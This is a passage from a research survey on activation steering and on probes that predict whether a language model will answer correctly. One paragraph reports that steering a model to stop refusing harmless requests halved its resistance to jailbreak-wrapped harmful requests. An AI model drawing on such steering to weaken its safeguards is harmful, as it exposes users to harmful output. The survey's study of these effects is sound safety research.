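The most ambitious recent version comes from control engineering. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat the layers of a model as successive moments in the life of a system that one wants to keep on course, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. They found that each layer responds to small changes in a roughly linear way. This lets them use a standard technique, the linear quadratic regulator, to plan corrections that reach a target while staying as small as possible. At layer k, the correction is

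u = (β\* − v·z)Kv

where z is the current hidden state at the last token, v is the mean-difference direction, v·z is the state's value along it, and β\* is the target value. The matrix K, computed in advance, takes account of how later layers will pass the change on. If the target is 3 and the state is already at 2.9, the correction is only a twentieth of what it would be at 1. The original method adds the same shift in both cases.

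Skifstad and colleagues compared the two methods on newer models, after tuning each for the best performance on its main task. They used MMLU to check for damage to general knowledge:

| Model | True\*informative: original | Li and colleagues' method | Optimal control | MMLU: original | Li and colleagues' method | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
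| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The original method slightly improved the scores of two of the four models and lowered those of the other two by one or two points. It no longer produces anything like the doubling seen in Alpaca, and in 2026 it is used mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Its effect on MMLU was small, with gains of at most 2.5 points.

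Optimal control achieved much higher scores, but the two larger models lost more than seven points on MMLU. This loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering towards truth helps a model access its own knowledge, because MMLU tests that access. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since a competing method called ODESteer reached 71.6 on TruthfulQA with Qwen 2.5 14B and lost less than a point on MMLU.

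### Side effects on related tasks

General benchmarks such as MMLU can miss damage to abilities close to the one being steered. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for such damage using questions paired with a short passage. They steered four models to follow the passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if a passage states that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, the model should answer Duke, even though Arkansas won.

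They then tested the steered models without a passage, and with one that was on the same topic but irrelevant, such as a statement that Kentucky won in 1996. In these two conditions, the right answer is the one the model remembers. With a mean-difference direction, the share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Model | Contradicting passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
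| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

Three of the four models almost completely lost the ability to ignore an irrelevant passage, and all five steering methods in the study caused losses of this kind in every model. The intervention is therefore less precise than it appears from the first two columns alone, where it seems to make models follow the passage while leaving their memory intact.

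This is because the examples used to find the direction included passages that the model should follow and questions without any passage, but no passage that it should ignore. The direction therefore seems to mean "use the passage" rather than "use the passage if it is relevant". A truth direction from TruthfulQA carries a similar risk, because the benchmark contains few questions to which the popular answer is right.

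Goyal and Daumé saw the same pattern when they steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B still refused most openly harmful requests, and its safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. When the same requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's safeguards, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Their interventions changed the hidden state at one layer and position, while the method of Li and colleagues changes dozens of heads, so the size of the losses may differ. The 2023 tests would not have revealed losses of this kind.

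### Wrong answers stay wrong

Ying and colleagues came closest to asking whether steering can release knowledge that a model fails to express. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, a set with carefully checked answers, and paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in

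log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, learned from all domains together, lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction mixes factual truth with whatever distinguishes honest answers from sycophantic ones. The direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general direction. These results suggest that a direction can be useful for detecting falsehoods in many domains but work poorly for correcting them.

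The effect also depended on which answer the model already favoured. The domain-specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 on the tenth of questions where the model was most confident of the right answer. They had almost no effect on the tenth where it did worst and initially preferred the wrong answer. When the directions helped, they made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the right one unchanged.

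These are small changes. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the model considers the wrong answer twice as likely as the right one, reversing its preference takes an increase of more than log 2 ≈ 0.69, about 14 times the average effect. At the strength Ying and colleagues tested, steering mostly made the model more confident in answers it already preferred. They shifted only one layer, and a stronger intervention might overturn more answers, but with a greater risk of side effects.

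## Predicting whether a model knows before it answers

Steering seldom turns a wrong answer into a right one, but knowing in advance that a model is about to get a question wrong would still be useful. Question-only probes try to predict this from the hidden state at the end of the question. If the probe predicts failure and the model then answers wrongly in a confident tone, the hidden state contained evidence of the likely error that the answer didn't show the user.

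### Choosing a label for "knows"

Training such a probe requires examples of what the model does and does not know, and researchers measure this in different ways. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) checks whether one answer, generated at temperature zero (greedy decoding), is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) samples 30 answers and uses the share that are correct. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) averages the model's accuracy over several questions about the same person or thing.

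Suppose that a model answers three questions about a novelist, once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling:

| Question | Greedy answer | Correct samples | Wrong samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Right | 4 | 6, all different years |
| Birthplace | Wrong | 4 | 6, all the same city |
| First publisher | Wrong | 0 | 10 |

Under greedy decoding, the model knows only the birth year. It knows none of the three facts if knowing requires more than half of the samples to be correct, and two if one correct sample is enough. An entity-level label gives the novelist a score of one third without recording which fact the model knows. The birth year and the birthplace have the same share of correct samples, but only the birth year passes the greedy test because the wrong birthplace samples give the same answer.

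A high share of correct samples can also come from chance. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time.

The choice of label affects how well a probe seems to work. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether three small Qwen models would solve mathematics problems, judging success by either the greedy answer or the most frequent of five sampled answers. For one model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 with the greedy label and 0.76 with the majority label. For another, it was 0.68 with the greedy label and 0.85 with the majority label. For the third, the label made almost no difference. The paper concludes that greedy success is generally easier to predict, but only one of the three models clearly fits that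 conclusion.

One can also define knowledge as what a model has been taught. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on some invented biographies and held out others. A classifier used the hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether the training set had included all, some or none of the requested facts. It was right in 67–69% of cases overall, but in only about half of the mixed ones. The label records exposure rather than recall, since a model can fail to reproduce a fact it has seen, as Calderon and colleagues found on a much larger scale.

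### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic added an output to language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The output computed this probability from the hidden state at the question's last token. For training, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

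They fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output. P(IK) therefore comes from a changed model, and the training may have created some of the information it relies on. For the largest model, the AUROC was:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
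| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The first four rows are the training tasks, so GSM8K is new to the model in both columns. Training on trivia alone transferred very well to arithmetic but poorly to math word problems. The probabilities were also badly calibrated on new tasks, and were mostly too low. Training on all four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K but made the model overconfident there instead.

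P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, even though the training questions came without supporting text. This suggests that the classifier was not just recognising obscure topics. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model had a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem also raised P(IK), while hints copied from a different problem lowered it. Hints taken from the model's own failed attempts partly misled the classifier.

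P(IK) depends on the model as well as the question. In a comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models, each model's P(IK) averaged 5 to 7 points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could answer.

### Recognising people and things

Gottesman and Geva went further by leaving out the question. Their probe, KEEN, predicts a model's accuracy on questions about a person or thing only from how the model processes the name. They gave the model the text "This document describes" followed by the name, and took the hidden states at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled and averaged these states, then trained a linear probe with a sigmoid on the result. The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and no entity appeared in both the training and test sets.

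In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, KEEN's score correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. At a correlation of 0.64, the score accounts for about 41% of the variation in accuracy between entities. Some of the rest is unavoidable noise, because five questions give only a rough estimate of what a model knows about an entity.

A second test compared KEEN's predictions with FActScore, which splits a biography written by the model into separate claims and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. The correlation was 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia 12B. A probe trained on question-answering accuracy also predicted FActScore, with a correlation of about 0.6, so its predictions were useful beyond question answering.

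KEEN's predictions might simply reflect how famous an entity is. The number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, but raw view counts are a weak baseline because a few celebrities receive enormous numbers of views. When Gottesman and Geva used a thresholded logarithm of the views instead, the correlation with Vicuna's FActScore rose to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN's correlation was higher in every other comparison. KEEN also tracked changes within a model. Further training of LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities raised their scores, while the scores of other entities tended to fall.

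These correlations do not show that a model uses any of this information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by intervening in the model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to reconstruct a hidden state as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, some features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B were active mainly on entities the model knew, and others mainly on entities it did not.

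Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues then used these features to steer the chat version of a model. Strengthening the features for unknown entities could make it refuse questions about people it knew, while strengthening those for known entities could make it invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the base model, so chat training seems to have linked refusal to a form of recognition that already existed.

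This is better evidence than any probe's accuracy that the model uses these features, but they influenced only whether it attempted an answer and did not supply the missing facts. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. If it decided whether to answer by recognising the novelist in the example above, it would attempt all three questions and get two wrong.

### From trivia to other questions

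Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues returned to whole questions and left their models unchanged. They tested six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each one, they took the hidden states at the end of TriviaQA questions and computed the mean-difference direction w between the questions that the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The score of a new question with hidden state h is

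score = (h − μ)·w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the question lies on the side of the questions the model gets right.

They chose one layer per model on 10,000 trivia questions, learned the direction from others, and applied it to five further sets. These asked for the country of a city, the birth year of a notable person, the winner of an Olympic gold medal, the result of a simple calculation, and the solution of a GSM8K problem. The researchers compared the direction with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence, given as a percentage. The other was a classifier that knew nothing about the model's hidden states. It used a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, and learned from the same trivia labels. Averaged over the six models, the AUROC was:

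| Test questions | Direction | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The direction transferred well to cities, people and simple arithmetic, and less well to medals, where the best score was 0.77, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of nearly 50,000.

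On trivia, the direction predicts a model's success no better than the question's text does. The paper describes it as slightly behind the linear text classifier, but a stronger text classifier built from decision trees beat it in all six models, by as much as 0.11. Much of a model's success on trivia is apparently predictable from the kind of question. The evidence that the direction captures information specific to the model therefore comes from the other datasets, where the text classifier did much worse. Even that evidence shows only that, when both methods learn from trivia, a score based on hidden states transfers better to the other datasets than one based on the question's text.

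The comparison with stated confidence bears most directly on whether models know more than they say. The direction predicted correctness better in almost every comparison, but stated confidence was sometimes a very weak baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as it would if the model gave nearly every question the same number. On simple arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction, so a capable model's stated confidence can sometimes predict its success better than a transferred probe does.

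Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that drew this reply had very low scores, generally lower than questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also measures confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, which may account for part of the link between low scores and that reply, because it would pull the direction towards whatever precedes the reply. Learning the direction again without those questions would show how much of the link remains.

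On GSM8K, no method did much better than guessing. A direction learned from GSM8K did better than one learned from trivia, so some information about success was present and the failure was largely due to poor transfer. The models solved only 11 to 44% of these problems, which suggests that they mostly answered without writing out their working. Most current models reason at length before answering a mathematics problem, so this experiment provides little evidence about them.

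### Mathematics and longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics and programming problems. The probes read the model's activations at the formatting tokens that follow the question and mark the beginning of the model's turn, rather than at the question's last word. On mathematics, the probe for Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem. The lead was smaller on programming, where success meant at least one correct program in five attempts. For Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B, the probe scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the word-based classifier did slightly better than the probe.

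Prediction became harder when the model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for reasoning effort. On mathematics, raising the effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the AUROC of a linear probe from 0.78 to 0.64. This is because the probe reads the model's state before the reasoning starts, and at high effort more of what determines the answer happens afterwards.

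The size of the decline is uncertain because the figures are averages over three test sets, and one of these, the 2025 AIME (an American school competition), has only 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked the two it failed. A small neural network reversed most of the decline, reaching 0.76, but on a larger set of competition problems the same kind of network did much worse than a linear probe at predicting the share of correct samples.

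### Predicting success during the reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states while the model reasons. Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers before settling on a final one. The researchers split each chain of reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model extract the answer in each part and judge whether it was correct. They then trained a small classifier to predict that judgment from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the part. Many of the best classifiers were linear.

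For an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, the classifiers' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on competition problems from the MATH dataset and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. They were well calibrated, with predicted probabilities usually within about 0.1 of the observed frequencies on average. Classifiers trained on mathematics transferred weakly to logic, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63. Classifiers trained on logic still ranked mathematics answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but their probabilities were no longer reliable.

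These classifiers assess an answer the model has already written, as truth probes do. Zhang and colleagues therefore also took hidden states from earlier in each part. A classifier was 79% accurate at its best and 65% accurate a tenth of the way through, and they interpret this as information about an answer still to come. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because about 77% of the model's provisional answers on MATH were right, so a classifier that always predicted "correct" would score about as well. The model also gave about six provisional answers per problem, many of which re-examine an earlier one, so a state from the middle of a check may follow an answer the model has already stated.

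The researchers stopped the reasoning as soon as the classifier gave a provisional answer a probability above 0.85 of being correct. This cut token use on MATH by 24% and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut token use by 19% without lowering accuracy. The model had evidently kept reasoning past many correct answers that the classifier could have identified from its hidden states.

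A hidden state partway through reasoning may also indicate only what the model will say. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write several lines before giving a yes-or-no verdict, for example on whether a sum was even. At every token, they compared the probabilities the model would give to the two verdicts if it had to finish there, which required no probe. Its preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, on average. On the hardest task, it settled early on the wrong verdict in eight cases, so a stable internal preference does not show that the verdict is correct.

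### Before any answer appears in the text

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, took more care to exclude answers that the model had already stated. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token, which gives four sets of hidden states to examine. An earlier test by Kirin had read everything before the line with the final answer, and an audit found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new test read only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning and included only cases where a detector found no answer in those tokens.

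On synthetic logic questions, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right. A baseline using the probabilities of the same 48 tokens reached 0.515, hardly better than guessing. The test set contained 412 answers, only 45 of them wrong, so the probe's advantage of 0.243 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.129 to 0.365.

The hidden-state probe did no better than the best classifier that used only the visible text. That classifier was DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict success from the question and the same 48 tokens, and it reached 0.770. A simpler classifier based on word counts reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned Qwen model reached 0.552. DeBERTa's result was fragile. When Kirin labelled each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose to 0.777. But DeBERTa matched the probe again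 on a second set of 1,164 harder questions, which were also labelled by the first answer. Much of what the probe detects is therefore also in the words the model has written, even though the model's token probabilities do not reveal it.

On that second set, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, did as well as the hidden states (0.681 and 0.683). Using both gave 0.734, an increase too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. This happened mainly in pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, so the probe may have detected that the model was answering too early. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a closely related model.

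### Abstaining and retrieving

A prediction of failure lets a system decline to answer, look something up or pass the question to a better model. For deciding whether to decline, a probe works considerably better when applied after the model has answered than before. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models so that their hidden states would predict success both before and after answering. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 before and 0.92 after.

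On MedQA, their system used the later score to refer 8.7% of questions to a person, which removed 32% of its wrong answers. Without referrals, it got 14.3% of questions wrong, so slightly over half of those it referred would have been errors. Referring the same number at random would have removed only 8.7% of the errors. On BBH, referring 10% of questions left wrong answers on 4.9% of all questions, compared with 7.6% when the researchers chose referrals by the probability of the answer.

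Sampling several answers can make a probe on a model's early reasoning redundant. In Kirin's experiments, using a probe to decide when to abstain raised accuracy by 4.2 points on the 70% of answers the probe accepted. But when several finished answers to a question were available, their agreement predicted success so well that adding the probe did not measurably improve the prediction.

Looking up documents for every question takes time and sometimes lowers accuracy. In *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B answered 71% of a set of TriviaQA questions correctly without a document, 89% with a correct document, 58% with an irrelevant one, and 36% with one altered to contain a false answer. Retrieving documents only when the model is likely to answer incorrectly without them could avoid some of this loss of accuracy.

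Liu and colleagues predicted success from the hidden state at the first token of the answer, slightly later than a question-only probe does. Their classifiers were about 75% accurate. For Llama 3 8B, the best layer reached 76%, compared with 70% for always predicting success. Asking that model for its confidence after it had answered reached 79%, but self-reported confidence rarely beat the classifier among the six models. They also used internal measurements to distinguish helpful documents from misleading ones, but studied this separately from predicting success. The accuracy a system would gain by retrieving documents only when a probe predicts failure has yet to be measured.

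### Choosing between models

Routing has the clearest measured gains. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, which were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. For each problem, the system chose the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the options cost 0.1 and 1. If their chances are 0.90 and 0.95, the values are 0.89 and 0.85, so the cheap model gets the problem. If the chances are 0.40 and 0.80, the values are 0.39 and 0.70, and the expensive one gets it.

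On MATH, this method matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. On the 30 AIME problems, it matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it chose a small mathematics model that was as accurate as the most expensive option at about a seventh of the cost, but a user could have used that small model for every problem. The researchers got these results by varying λ, so a user who has to fix λ in advance may save less.

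Alkiek and colleagues tested two situations, and early prediction was more useful in one than in the other. In the first, a 4-billion-parameter model on a single device could answer directly or reason first. Their system came within 0.8 points of the accuracy of always reasoning, averaged over three question sets, and was 2.7 times faster. On MedQA it scored 85.7% in 33 seconds per question, while always reasoning scored 86.2% in 81 seconds. The gain came from checking the direct answer after the model had written it. Tuning switched off the question-only probe on all three sets, because a direct answer took little compute and the early prediction was not accurate enough to justify skipping that answer.

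On a server with four sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the question-only probe improved accuracy by letting the system skip small models that were likely to fail, without waiting for their answers. On MedQA, the system was 81.8% accurate at 11.6 seconds per question, while two earlier methods that always started with the smallest model reached just under 70% in about the same time. Without the early skip, the system's accuracy was 6.3 points lower. The largest model alone was 88.4% accurate but took 29.9 seconds per question.

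The probes were less successful at raising accuracy above the largest model's. Alkiek and colleagues had models of all four sizes answer every MedQA question, then chose the answer with the highest predicted chance of being right. This scored 89.7%, only 1.3 points above the largest model, at about twice its latency. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 95.3%. Each probe had learned to compare different questions for one model, and the probes' scores were a poor guide to which of two models was right about the same question.

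## Whether probes read self-knowledge, difficulty or truth

A probe can predict a model's mistakes without detecting anything the model knows about itself. Some questions are hard for most models, so a probe that recognises them will often predict mistakes correctly. A probe might also detect that the model would approve of its own answer, whether or not the answer is true, or that the model is recalling a strong association. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 look for cases where these explanations predict different results.

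### Patterns in the questions

The objection that probes just recognise difficult questions applies most strongly to question-only probes. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) traced much of these probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions.

An experiment by Ashuach and colleagues supports this. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into the sentence "This text discusses X, Y and Z", and trained probes on the resulting hidden states to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On three sets of factual questions, these probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the amount by which the original probes' AUROC exceeded 0.5. On the MATH competition problems they kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate how advanced a problem is. On GSM1K, a set of school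 arithmetic problems, they did no better than guessing, since a word such as "savings" is little guide to the calculation required.

The names and nouns therefore account for much of what a probe detects in factual questions. But these probes read the states of the same model whose success they were predicting, and one model may know a name that another doesn't. So the experiment can't separate a question's general difficulty from that model's own familiarity with the names in it.

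Xia and colleagues, who found that giving a model the first letter often brings out a missing word, also compared several signals computed from the models. The signals separated words a model could name from words it persistently failed to name, and two were available before the model produced any output. But the signals did not reliably separate failures in which the model recognised the word from those in which it didn't. A signal that tracks how rare or difficult a word is could produce the same pattern.

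### Predicting another model's mistakes

If a model has private information about its own success, it should predict that success better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict from an MMLU question alone whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen 2.5 72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

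These accuracies are less informative than they look. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do equally well. AUROC is a better measure here, but a direct comparison still mixes self-knowledge with general skill at prediction. Averaging over both models in a pair removes most of that problem, because each model then predicts its own answers once and the other's once. In the table, each figure is the AUROC of a model predicting its own success minus the AUROC of the other model predicting that same success:

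| Pair | First model's answers | Second model's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B | +0.031 | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B | −0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |

All three averages are positive, but they are tiny and could easily be noise. They are consistent with Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

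When the predictor could also see the answer, its knowledge of the subject mattered much more than whether it had written the answer. Qwen 2.5 72B, the stronger of the two large models on MMLU, judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama scored 0.788 on its own answers. In a test of five smaller models without fine-tuning, Qwen 3 8B was the best judge of every model's answers, and it scored lowest when judging its own answers.

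Records of past performance also helped predict correctness. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 3 8B model on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted each model's correctness better than a predictor trained only on that model's answers, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. It also beat a predictor trained specifically for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight. The factors that make an answer likely to be wrong are evidently similar across models.

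But neither version of the experiment examines hidden states directly. Fine-tuning on thousands of graded answers changes the model and may overwrite a weak private signal. The version without fine-tuning uses only the model's output, so it would miss anything the model doesn't express.

### How agreement hides private information

Ashuach and colleagues trained linear probes on models' hidden states at the end of each question, without changing the models. To predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states and others on those of Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B for the same questions. The labels for all the probes recorded whether Llama answered each question correctly.

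They suspected that comparing these probes on ordinary test sets would hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

Suppose that models A and B agree on 80 questions out of 100, and that we want to predict A's success. A's hidden states contain a noisy private signal that is right 80% of the time on any kind of question. B's states reveal perfectly whether B will succeed but contain nothing about A. The two probes would make the following numbers of correct predictions about A:

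| Probe | 80 questions on which A and B agree | 20 questions on which they disagree | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A's states | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| On B's states | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The totals are equal, although only the probe on A's states has private information about A. The other probe does well because B usually succeeds on the same questions as A. The difference appears only on the 20 questions where the models disagree.

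Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all kinds of questions but also tested them on the disagreements alone. They did not train on the disagreements alone, because a probe could then have learned to read B's signal in reverse.

On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's states. For factual questions, the probe on Gemma's own states beat the best probe on another model's states by about 0.02 AUROC, but Gemma's states were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may represent questions better. Llama's and Qwen's own states gave practically no advantage, and no model's own states gave a reliable advantage in mathematics.

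On the disagreements, own-state probes did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The paper describes the advantage as about 5%, meaning that the own-state probe closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. In an analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains in AUROC itself were mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. The own-state probe had a similar advantage for this larger Qwen on two of the three datasets.

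The two ways of stating the gain also show how well the probes did overall. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance between the other model's probe and a perfect score of 1. That distance must have been 0.5, so the other model's probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation gives own-state scores between 0.50 and 0.57 for all three smaller models. These are averages over layers, but even at the best layer the scores stay below 0.6. The private signal is therefore statistically detectable but close to useless for predicting whether a model will answer any one of these questions correctly.

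Testing on disagreements also exaggerates the advantage. In the example, the probe on B's states gets all 20 disagreements wrong, which is worse than guessing, because B's signal is misleading whenever the models disagree. A gap on these questions can therefore come partly from the other model's private information misleading its probe. That would still be evidence that models have such information, but the gap doesn't measure how much a model's own states would improve predictions on ordinary questions. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions can't explain the gap because difficulty should weaken both probes equally, but selecting disagreements doesn't affect both probes equally.

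The advantage on factual questions was absent in early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew after that. This fits the idea that a model retrieves facts from its own parameters as it processes the question. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that each of two models gave higher predictions of success on questions that only it could answer.

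In mathematics, a model's own states had no such advantage, even on disagreements, and on GSM1K the other models' states were usually better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's structure determines its difficulty, and that any model can read this structure. The timing of the probe could also matter, because the models wrote up to about 2,000 tokens of working after the state it read. Timing did matter when Lugoloobi and colleagues let a model reason for longer.

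### Correctness and the model's own verdict

A probe that reads a completed answer faces a different rival explanation. Models usually approve of their correct answers more often than their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness could learn to predict the model's self-judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by sorting answers into four groups:

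| | Model judges the answer correct | Model judges the answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

For example, if a model outputs 197 for 14 × 14 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether this is correct, the answer belongs in group C.

Lu read the hidden state at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the request for a verdict. Let A, B, C and D also stand for the average hidden states of the four groups. The difference A − D compares correct answers that the model accepts with wrong ones that it rejects, so it mixes the two properties. It splits exactly into two directions:

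self-judgement direction = \[(A − B) + (C − D)\] / 2

correctness direction = \[(A − C) + (B − D)\] / 2

The self-judgement direction compares accepted with rejected answers, weighting correct and wrong ones equally. The correctness direction compares correct with wrong answers, weighting accepted and rejected ones equally. Adding the two formulas gives A − D.

The test then uses only groups B and C, where correctness and the verdict conflict. A direction that tracks correctness should score B above C, and one that tracks self-judgement should score C above B. Lu found the directions on either mathematics problems or questions about which actor played a film character, and tested them on the other subject. For each direction, the table shows the AUROC for predicting the property after which it is named, averaged over the middle to late layers:

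| Model | Self-judgement, mathematics to films | Correctness, mathematics to films | Self-judgement, films to mathematics | Correctness, films to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
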